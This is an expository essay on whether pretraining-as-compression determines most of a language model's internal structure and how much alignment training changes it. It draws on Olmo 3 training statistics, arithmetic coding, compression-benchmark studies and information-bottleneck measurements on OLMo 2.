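# Pretraining, compression and the internal structure of language models, and how far alignment training can change it

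## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an assistant in two broad steps. In pretraining, the network becomes a base model by learning to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from web pages, academic papers and code. In post-training, developers train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to shape the model's values, safety and character.

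Many researchers hold that pretraining determines most of what goes on inside a language model and that post-training changes little of it. They often argue this is because predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and compression pushes a network to organise itself around the regularities in what people write. If they are right, alignment training mostly selects and refines what the model learned in pretraining, and a developer who wants a different kind of assistant may have to change the pretraining data.

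### Tokens, representations and probes

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every entry a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

A typical language model has several dozen layers between its input and output. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. As a result, when a question follows a passage, information about the passage can reach the answer only through positions after the passage, as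 Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*.

These vectors are the model's representations. The model computes them afresh for each text using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Training therefore changes the representations only by changing the weights.

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The representational geometry is how the points for different texts are arranged relative to one another. A feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. For example, the further a text's vector lies along the direction for "French", the more strongly the model represents the text as French. One vector can lie far along many directions at once, so it can carry many features.

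Researchers often use a linear probe to find out whether a model represents some property. For example, they run a thousand true and false statements through the model, record the vectors at one layer, and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a coefficient, adds up the results, and labels the statement true if the sum is above some threshold. If it also sorts new statements correctly, then a weighted sum is enough to distinguish true statements from false ones using the representation. This does not show that the model itself uses the information. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, either. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that a model's representations in principle preserve everything about the input, so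 a probe can only test how easy the information is to extract.

### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that show the relative sizes of these stages for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

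| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected documents, maths and code problems, instruction data, written-out reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers with reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens |
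| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning (RLVR) | Prompts with a way to score the answer | 104,869 prompts |

In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). For Olmo 3 Think, a strong model wrote the better answers and a much weaker model wrote the worse ones. At that stage, training further on the strong model's answers by imitation lowered performance, but training the model to prefer them to the weaker model's answers raised it.

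RLVR, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has the model write its own answers. Olmo 3 produces eight per prompt, and for a maths problem a checking program awards 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Suppose two of the eight are correct. The average is 0.25, so training pushes the two correct answers up with a weight of 0.75 and the six wrong ones down with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from the contrast and the algorithm drops the group. (Olmo 3 also includes some open-ended chat in this stage, which another language model scores.)

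Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as SFT. Other measures give less lopsided ratios. The reinforcement learning dataset has only 104,869 prompts, but the model learned from about 717,000 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, because training ran for 1,400 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for everything up to the base model and about 9 for post-training, though the 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings. They later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors.

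The borders between stages are also partly a matter of labelling. Olmo 3's midtraining includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and the team calls the resulting model "Base". Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which reports on another open model, describes about 11 trillion tokens as pretraining, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the first 8 trillion as pretraining and the rest as midtraining. Comparing a "base" model with its assistant version therefore tends to understate the effect of assistant-like text, because the base model has often already seen a fair amount of it.

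### Prediction as code length

The link between prediction and compression is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. Tokens that the model expects can have short codes, and surprising tokens need long ones. The ideal length for a token to which the model gives probability p is

−log₂ p bits.

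A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. The code length of a text is the sum of the bits for each of its tokens. Arithmetic coding produces files of very nearly this size.

Take the words "The Danube flows", and suppose the text continues "into the Black Sea", one token per word. An imaginary model might assign these probabilities:

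| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| into | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Black | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| Sea | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The four tokens take 6.04 bits, or 1.51 bits each on average. Without any model, picking one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so the same four tokens would take more than 66. Suppose training teaches the model that the Danube ends in the Black Sea, so that it gives "Black" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.125. That token then takes 1 bit instead of 3, which lowers the total to 4.04 bits, and the model saves the same two bits every time a text states this fact.

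Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training tokens, which is also the average code length. Training software generally uses natural logarithms, and dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. Since models cut text into tokens differently, researchers often divide the total code length by the number of bytes in the text rather than the number of tokens. The continuation above is 19 bytes long, including spaces, so its code length is 0.32 bits per byte under the first model and 0.21 under the second. Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte on reference answers to compare small trial models that were still too weak to solve maths and coding problems outright.

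Only some stages of training minimise a code length. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training objectives of a small model from the previous generation, OLMo 2. Midtraining uses cross-entropy plus a small penalty that keeps training stable. SFT also uses cross-entropy, but only on the assistant's tokens, so its loss measures how many bits it takes to encode the answer given the prompt.

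The identity between loss and code length no longer holds for DPO. Its loss depends on how far the bits per token needed to encode the preferred answer have fallen since the start of the stage, compared with the fall for the rejected answer. The loss decreases as the preferred answer's reduction grows relative to the rejected one's. It can decrease even when both answers take more bits to encode, provided that the increase is larger for the rejected one. RLVR is even further from compression because it has no fixed text to encode, only answers that the model writes and a checker scores.

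### Two claims joined by a "because"

Many researchers hold that pretraining forms most of the finished assistant's internal organisation, and that it does so because prediction is compression.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a version of the first part that concerns character. In this account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its summary of the idea that post-training fleshes out this persona, for example by making it especially knowledgeable and helpful, without fundamentally changing its nature.

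The second part requires a premise beyond the arithmetic of code length, because any predictor compresses. Even a table of how often each word follows each other word does so, and we wouldn't expect it to contain a concept of anger. The further premise is that the most efficient way for a network of limited size to shorten its codes is to represent whatever produced the text. Anthropic reasons this way about emotion concepts inside its models. Angry people write differently from contented people, so a system that has to predict human writing benefits from internal representations that link emotional situations to the behaviour that follows them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how networks learn, and only looking inside them can confirm it.

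Compression in the Danube example is lossless, since the receiver recovers every word, but "compression" has a second meaning in this literature. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats a language model as lossy compression, in which training keeps only the information that serves the model's objective. It measures this compression against the information bottleneck, the trade-off between keeping little information about the input and keeping what predicts the output. A falling loss means shorter codes by definition, but it does not guarantee that the model's representations discard more information, so researchers have to measure that separately.

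Each part of the claim could be true without the other. If only the first is true, pretraining might form most of the organisation because it comes first, starting from random weights, and uses over a hundred times more text than SFT. Training on the same documents with a quite different objective might then produce a similar structure. The persona account would still hold in that case. It depends on pretraining text being full of characters and on the model learning to imitate them, but not on compression being the reason the model stores them as it does.

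Conversely, compression could be what shapes representations, and post-training could still reshape them heavily. The second part gives some reason to expect this, because SFT also minimises a code length, but on different text. If pressure for short codes organises a network, the same pressure should reorganise it when the text changes. How much it does so would depend on the amount of new text and the size of the updates.

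*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) attributes the phases in representation geometry during pretraining to two conditions: cross-entropy training on tokens of very unequal frequency, and representations with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has entries. This favours an explanation like the one in the second part of the claim. But the paper also finds that post-training transforms the geometry further, with SFT and DPO changing it in one direction and RLVR in the other. That result does not fit a strong reading of the first part, on which the geometry is more or less finished when pretraining ends.

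### Five meanings of "changes little"

Researchers agree that post-training changes behaviour. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of the extended reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model's score rose from 37.0 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions, and from 64.8 to 83.6 on safety tests. Researchers who say that post-training changes little are referring to the inside of the model, and they mean at least five different things. Their studies test different claims, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

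*Few weights move.* This is the most literal meaning, and one can check it by subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's. Researchers more often cite indirect evidence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues collect many results in which training a small add-on, with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, was enough to adapt it to a new task. Those results show that a small change can be enough, but not that developers make only a small one. Olmo 3's settings do suggest smaller changes in the later stages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining. It was 0.00005 in SFT, 0.000001 in reinforcement learning and 0.00000008 in preference training. Still, the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effects, since a small change in the right place can reverse an answer.

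*Few features are new.* The claim is that the assistant has few concepts that the base model lacked. To test this, researchers train a second, simpler network to break each model's representations down into a dictionary of features, and then compare the dictionaries. One variant, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary from both models at once and shows which entries they share. Vergara-Browne and colleagues began their project with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for building dictionaries, but gave them up after some months because two runs on the same checkpoint produced vastly different features. When the dictionaries vary this much between runs, a feature that seems new in the assistant may also exist in the base model but be missing from its dictionary.

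*The representations stay, but their readout changes.* The readout is how a model turns what it represents into an answer. A base model might represent a statement as false and still call it true, and post-training might correct the answer without changing the representation. Laubrock found something close to this for negated statements. Probes recovered their truth almost without error in every model he tested, but several base models did not use that information in their answers, and post-training fixed those answers. In some of his cases the change depended on weights in the early or middle layers, and in some the representation of the text also contributed, so he warns against picturing the readout as a thin final layer.

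*Little information is added.* One can measure the change by the number of bits needed to specify it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this measure to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects format and style. The number of bits can be small even when many weights change. Training on a hundred examples can slightly change every weight in a network, but anyone with the base model, the examples and the training script can reproduce the result exactly, so the change contains no more information than the examples and the script do. A small amount of information can also have a large effect on behavior, since a single bit is enough to specify "refuse" instead of "comply".

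*The change is easily undone.* This meaning concerns whether the assistant returns towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further, on harmless text or on text that works against its alignment, and whether it returns faster than it left. The proposed tendency to do so is called elasticity. A before-and-after comparison cannot test for it, because a large change may be easier to reverse than a small one. For anyone who plans to release a model's weights, this may be the most important meaning, since other people can then train the model as they like.

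## Language models as lossless compressors of text

Arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress text into a file. It represents the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

### A text as one number

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI" and an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.3 and X 0.25, so A gets the piece from 0 to 0.45. The first letter is A, so the sender keeps that piece and divides it using the model's probabilities for the next letter, which are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The second letter is I, so the sender keeps the piece from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to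 between 0.322 and 0.341.

The sender then looks for a short binary number that picks out this interval. Each bit halves the range from 0 to 1, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The bits 0101010 lead to the range from 0.328125 to 0.3359375, which lies wholly inside the final interval, so these seven bits are the compressed file. Stored in the usual way, the four letters would take 32 bits. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. It also lies between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second is I. (The receiver also has to know when to stop, for example from an agreed length.)

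If a better model gives each correct letter after the first a probability of 0.9, the final interval runs from about 0.081 to 0.409. The three bits 001 are then enough, because they stand for the range from 0.125 to 0.25, which lies inside that interval. The width of the final interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, so better predictions leave a wider interval, which needs fewer bits. The file is less than two bits longer than the ideal code length, however long the text is.

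### Text models that compress pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues combined arithmetic coding with models that are now several generations old: Meta's Llama 2, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and some tiny transformers they trained on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The models worked on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, while the standard compression programs gzip and LZMA2 could use the whole file. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

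| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Tiny transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG (58.5%) and speech better than FLAC (30.3%), although those formats were designed for images and audio.

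The weights stayed fixed, so the large models must have picked up the patterns of images and speech from the earlier part of each chunk. Their compression did improve as they read further into a chunk. The tiny transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. The large models had more parameters and more varied training text, so this comparison doesn't show which made the difference. The text column probably overstates Chinchilla's performance a little, since its training data included Wikipedia.

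The last column adds the size of the weights, at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed gigabyte 140 times as large as the original. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before its total output, including the weights, was smaller than LZMA2's.

### Code length and benchmark scores

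If prediction is compression, models that compress text better might also be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 public base models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured each model's bits per character on web pages, code and mathematics papers, chosen to be newer than most of the models' training data, and compared these measurements with scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each subject area. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

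The correlation depended on which text the models compressed, and was much weaker when the team compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. The team also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions the result for programming. Earlier work had treated code as a kind of natural language, although code has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions.

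A correlation across models can't establish that compression produces ability, because larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both. The study also doesn't support the view that alignment training changes little. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because these no longer predict arbitrary text, and because abilities are commonly believed to stay relatively fixed during alignment. They assumed the latter and didn't test it.

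### The argument from short codes to structure

Neither study looked inside a model. The step from short codes to internal structure relies on the minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data. It selects the model H that minimises a total of two costs:

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the other term is the code length of the data x given the model. A pattern belongs in the model if it saves more bits than it takes to store. In the earlier example, knowing where the Danube ends saved two bits per mention. If that fact takes 40 bits to store, including it gives a net saving after the first 20 mentions. A more general rule, for example that "flows into the" after a river's name usually precedes a body of water, saves bits on every river.

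A compressor that comes close to the minimum code length has to exploit the regularities in text, and storing a pattern once takes less space than storing a separate version for every context. This is the reasoning behind the premise that short codes require a model to represent whatever produced the text.

It would apply to any compressor that minimised the total, but neural networks may reach short codes by other routes.

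### Any predictor compresses, and any compressor predicts

A compressor can also be used as a language model. If adding a letter to a text makes gzip's output k bits longer, we can give that letter a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords. Gzip produced strings of near-random letters, whereas Chinchilla produced fluent sentences about peers and their titles.

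Gzip shortens files by finding repeated strings. These are real regularities, but like a table of word counts, gzip works without concepts. The argument that language models learn concepts because they compress text therefore has to rest on how well they compress it. Reducing text to 8% of its original size, compared with 32% for gzip, requires regularities that gzip misses, but we can't tell from the percentage what they are.

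*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a link between compression and comprehension against the zip-file objection. It replies that all compression reflects some sensitivity to structure, but that compression alone doesn't settle what the compressor has understood. That seems right, but it gives up the stronger claim that compression is enough to show comprehension.

### The same output from different insides

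We could know a model's outputs perfectly and still not know how it is organised internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

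The two networks produced matching outputs with very different internal structures. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could display the activity of every hidden neuron as an image and follow how each network built up the picture. The Picbreeder network divided the work among its parts in a fairly orderly way. The trained network had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation, where "fractured" means that the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that functions which ought to be independent interfere with each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a portrait might also change the foliage behind it. When the researchers varied individual weights, the Picbreeder network was much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture.

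This is a counterexample to the idea that networks that perform equally well must have the same internal structure, but it is weaker evidence about language models. A network that draws one picture sees every possible input during training, while a language model must handle text it has never seen, which may favour more unified mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues extend their hypothesis to large models only by analogy.

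If the hypothesis does extend to them, it matters for post-training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses it in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still behave differently under intervention. Fine-tuning is an intervention on the weights, so two base models with the same pretraining loss might respond quite differently to the same alignment training.

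### How much the weights really contain

Pretraining minimises the code length of the data but, apart from small penalties, leaves out L(H), the length of the model's own description, which is why the weights can take up 140 gigabytes. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which applies code length to systems built around language models, points out that a message can be very short because the decoder already holds the relevant structure. Chinchilla's 8.3% likewise measures only what remains to be sent to someone who already has the weights.

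The file size of a language model's weights overstates how much information they contain. In prequential coding, the sender doesn't transmit the weights at all. The sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first piece of training text with that network, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it identically before moving on to the next piece. At the end both have the trained model, though the sender has transmitted only the encoded training text. The code length for each piece is given by the network's loss on that piece just before training on it.

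Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build on this to measure the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, they take the program P* with the lowest total description length, and they split that total into two parts:

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the program;
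- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the bits that the data still need on average.

Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an endlessly repeated "01" has little of either. The time limit matters for the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, all of which comes from a short program and a short seed. An observer who can't recover the seed in the time available sees only noise and learns nothing.

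Limited computation can also give a learner more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes emerge that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited time could predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited observer does better by learning the kinds of shape and how they behave. Similarly, a network can't simulate a writer's brain, so it may predict text better by representing the writer's moods and intentions. I don't expect theory alone to give the compression argument stronger support than this.

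Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first 200,000 tokens and then stays there. The area is 600,000 bits, so the model has absorbed about 75 kilobytes of structure, however large its weights are. A more rigorous method trains a student model on text from a teacher model and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods often rank datasets similarly.

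Some orderings of the same data led to a worse training loss but higher epiplexity and better performance on unfamiliar tasks. A shorter code for the data therefore doesn't always mean more structure in the model. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, start from the trained weights instead. Their theory considers what share of all possible weight settings gives nearly the same predictions. If one setting in 1,024 does, ten bits are enough to pick out that region, because the exact weights within it don't matter. With n training samples, the number of bits needed to specify a good enough model grows roughly as λ log n. The learning coefficient λ is lower for simpler solutions, which occupy wider regions.

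They checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the weights, for instance by storing each number less precisely, until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ could be compressed less, and for reduced precision the relationship was close to linear over much of training. So the weights can be described in fewer bits than their file size suggests, and the number of bits needed varies between models in a way that can't be determined from the loss alone.

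### From patterns in data to structure in the model

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes how training could favour simple solutions without measuring their length. It treats the loss as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The patterns in the data determine the landscape's shape. Training moves downhill, so this shape influences which internal mechanisms form, and those mechanisms determine how the model handles new inputs. Models tend to learn a pattern earlier and more firmly when it explains more of the data. Small language models, for example, first learn which words follow each other, then longer sequences, and later more complex structures such as nested brackets.

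The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which mostly describes an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs up all possible weight settings at once. Suppose it has to choose between a simple solution and a more accurate but more complex one. After n samples, the log odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

Δλ · ln n − Δℓ · n

where Δλ is its advantage in simplicity and Δℓ is its extra loss per sample. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the learner prefers the simple solution until about 9,100 samples and the accurate one after that. The accuracy term grows faster, so it wins eventually, but with limited data the learner may settle on a simplification of what the developers wanted.

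Gradient descent follows a single path and needn't behave like this learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case where small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. This is far from showing that the formula applies to large language models.

On this account, fine-tuning and preference training, like pretraining, work through the data that the model learns from, and they can also reshape its structure. However, a model may learn a shortcut that fits most of the alignment examples but fails elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also take the ease of undoing safety training as a sign that current methods produce only shallow structures. The formula doesn't predict this shallowness, because it describes learning that starts from a broad distribution, not from a pretrained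 model.

### The form of a claim without its evidence

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Matthew Kelly of Library Management Australia draws a philosophical conclusion from compression. He writes that calling a language model a pattern matcher is like calling a river "just gravity acting on water". That description identifies the force correctly but omits the structure the force produces.

Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that this structure lacks the links between particular claims and their evidence. Training preserves what recurs across texts, such as grammar, genre, the shape of an argument and the usual form of a citation, but these links don't recur in that way. A model can learn where phrases like "Smith (2019) shows that" belong. According to Kelly, it can't learn from compression alone to use "Smith (2019)" as a pointer to what Smith's text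 contains. A larger model will be right more often but still won't generate its claims from the evidence, a limit Kelly calls the Grounding Ceiling. A system that looks up documents can supply the missing links, but in Kelly's view it does so through a separate component.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that training encodes only what recurs. A model with enough capacity can lower its cross-entropy loss by memorising any training text, even a rare one. Kelly could accept this, because a memorised citation still doesn't come from consulting the source. The dispute is then about what counts as a link to evidence. Smith's paper influences the model's answer through training, but a reader can't trace that influence from the answer alone.

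In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly writes that alignment training "modifies the geometry itself" instead of adding a layer of control on top. He also holds that the overall organisation comes mainly from pretraining. Both claims can be true if alignment training reshapes parts of a structure that it couldn't have built, but they don't establish how large those parts are.

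He proposes a way to investigate one aspect of this. Suppose that a model has stable modes of behaviour, such as refusing, apologising or writing at length. Researchers can push it into or out of a mode by adding a vector to its activations, and compare the smallest push that works in each direction:

A = R_out / R_in

If leaving is harder than entering, A is greater than 1. Kelly's account predicts this even for modes that alignment training didn't target, such as wordiness, and it predicts that the model will resist small pushes and then switch abruptly. If only refusal and similar modes are hard to leave, and the model leaves them gradually, the simpler explanation is that alignment training reinforced those modes. Elasticity is a separate question about further training. Kelly proposes the ratio but reports no measurements of it. His stronger claim, that we can't assume post-training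 rewrites the modes formed in pretraining, is explicitly conditional on finding that such modes exist.

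## Compression measured during the pretraining of OLMo 2

Two groups studied whether a model's representations become simpler during pretraining, using checkpoints that the Allen Institute saved while training OLMo 2. Henry Conklin and colleagues, in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated how much information the representations carry about the surrounding text. Melody Zixuan Li and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated how many dimensions the representations occupy. Both groups found that representations expand early in pretraining and contract later. Both call the contraction compression, but they measured different quantities and disagree about some of the same models.

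### The information bottleneck

A JPEG file saves space by leaving out subtle variations in colour that people rarely notice. What it can leave out depends on who will look at the picture. The information bottleneck applies this idea to representations. Let X be the input, Z the representation and Y what the model has to predict. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The best representation is the one that minimises

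I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. The number β is the weight given to expressivity relative to complexity. If β is 4, a detail that adds one bit of complexity is worth keeping only if it adds more than a quarter of a bit of expressivity. When β is close to zero, no detail is worth keeping, so every input gets the same representation. The representation keeps everything that helps with prediction when β is very large.

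For example, much the same text follows "big" and "large", so a model that represents them very differently has higher complexity but gains little expressivity. The bottleneck favours moving their representations closer together.

The pretraining loss measures prediction error and has no term for I(X;Z), so pretraining doesn't minimise this expression. Whether ordinary training still brings a model close to the optimum is an empirical question. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted in 2015 that it would, in two phases. Expressivity would rise in a fitting phase, and then complexity would fall in a compression phase. They expected the compression phase to produce representations that generalise well.

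Conklin and colleagues summarise how well a model is doing by dividing its expressivity by its complexity. A model with an expressivity of 0.08 and a complexity of 0.10 scores 0.8. A score near 1 means that nearly all the information the model keeps about the input also helps to predict the output.

### Estimating information with 100 random directions

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so Conklin and colleagues use a method called soft entropy. They scale every vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and draw 100 random directions. For each vector, they calculate how closely it aligns with each random direction and turn the results into 100 shares that add up to 1. They average these shares over all positions to get a single distribution, then divide its entropy by the largest possible value to get a number between 0 and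 1.

To obtain the complexity, they repeat the calculation separately for each token, using only the positions where that token occurs. They subtract the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each token is, from the overall entropy. Here is an imaginary case with two equally common words and only four directions:

| Stage | Shares for "big" | Shares for "large" | Overall entropy | Entropy within each word | Complexity |
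|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Later | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The two words have moved closer together, so a vector's direction now gives less information about which word produced it. The overall entropy hasn't changed.

For X, the team uses only the last one to four tokens of the preceding text. Using all of it would be ideal, but most long passages occur only once, which leaves nothing to average over. For Y, they use the same number of following tokens. They look beyond the next token because the representation at one position also feeds into predictions at later positions, so training adjusts it to help with those too. Their main estimates use 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, and average over all of a model's layers.

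### Expansion and contraction at different sizes

As predicted, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model first gained expressivity, then lost complexity while its expressivity held roughly steady. The second phase began as the loss on web text started to level off, and it took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then contracted. The 7-billion model showed the same pattern with half as many random directions, and with exam questions or assistant conversations instead of web pages.

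When Conklin and colleagues used three or four tokens of context instead of one, expressivity also fell late in pretraining. This departs from the original theory, in which a network discards information about the input but keeps what it needs for the output. They suggest that preceding and following text are so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

The 1-billion-parameter model expanded but never went through the second phase. Its measurements oscillated and drifted slowly away from the optimum. The team suggests that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens, contracted somewhat but also did not get close to the optimum.

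Results from Pythia complicate this. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed late in training, whereas the 6.9-billion one was still expanding. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 7.5% of the number used for the 1-billion OLMo 2 model. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model was undertrained and that the smaller one had a small enough dataset to compress well. This is plausible, but it means that almost any failure to compress can be made to fit the theory, as a case of either too little data or too much for the model's size. A better test would be to predict which models will compress before training models of one size on different amounts of the same data.

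### What a model can be said to forget

Strictly speaking, these models may lose no information about their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different representations. Because a transformer's calculations are smooth, two prompts can share a representation only at exceptional settings of the weights. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing such a setting, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto one either. The team ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same representation. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at one layer, by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there.

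If the representation identifies the prompt exactly, then I(X;Z) is the information in the prompt, and training can't reduce it. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) had already made a similar point about networks without internal noise, calling this mutual information "provably vacuous". Earlier researchers had obtained falling estimates by sorting activations into bins, but Goldfeld and colleagues showed that such estimates track clustering, the tendency of similar inputs to get nearby representations.

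Soft entropy is a smoothed version of binning, so it probably measures clustering too. In the table above, the late representations of "big" and "large" are harder to distinguish at the resolution of the estimate, but they still differ, and a precise enough measurement could always tell them apart. Conklin and colleagues claim only to estimate a value for comparing models on the same data, not the true entropy.

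This weakens the analogy with a JPEG, which permanently discards part of the picture. But clustering may matter more for the model's behaviour than strict loss of information would, because later layers read a representation with limited precision, and a difference too small for them to use is effectively absent. The transformer design also makes thorough forgetting unlikely. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, tend to inhibit compression, and cites evidence that even late layers hold very rich information.

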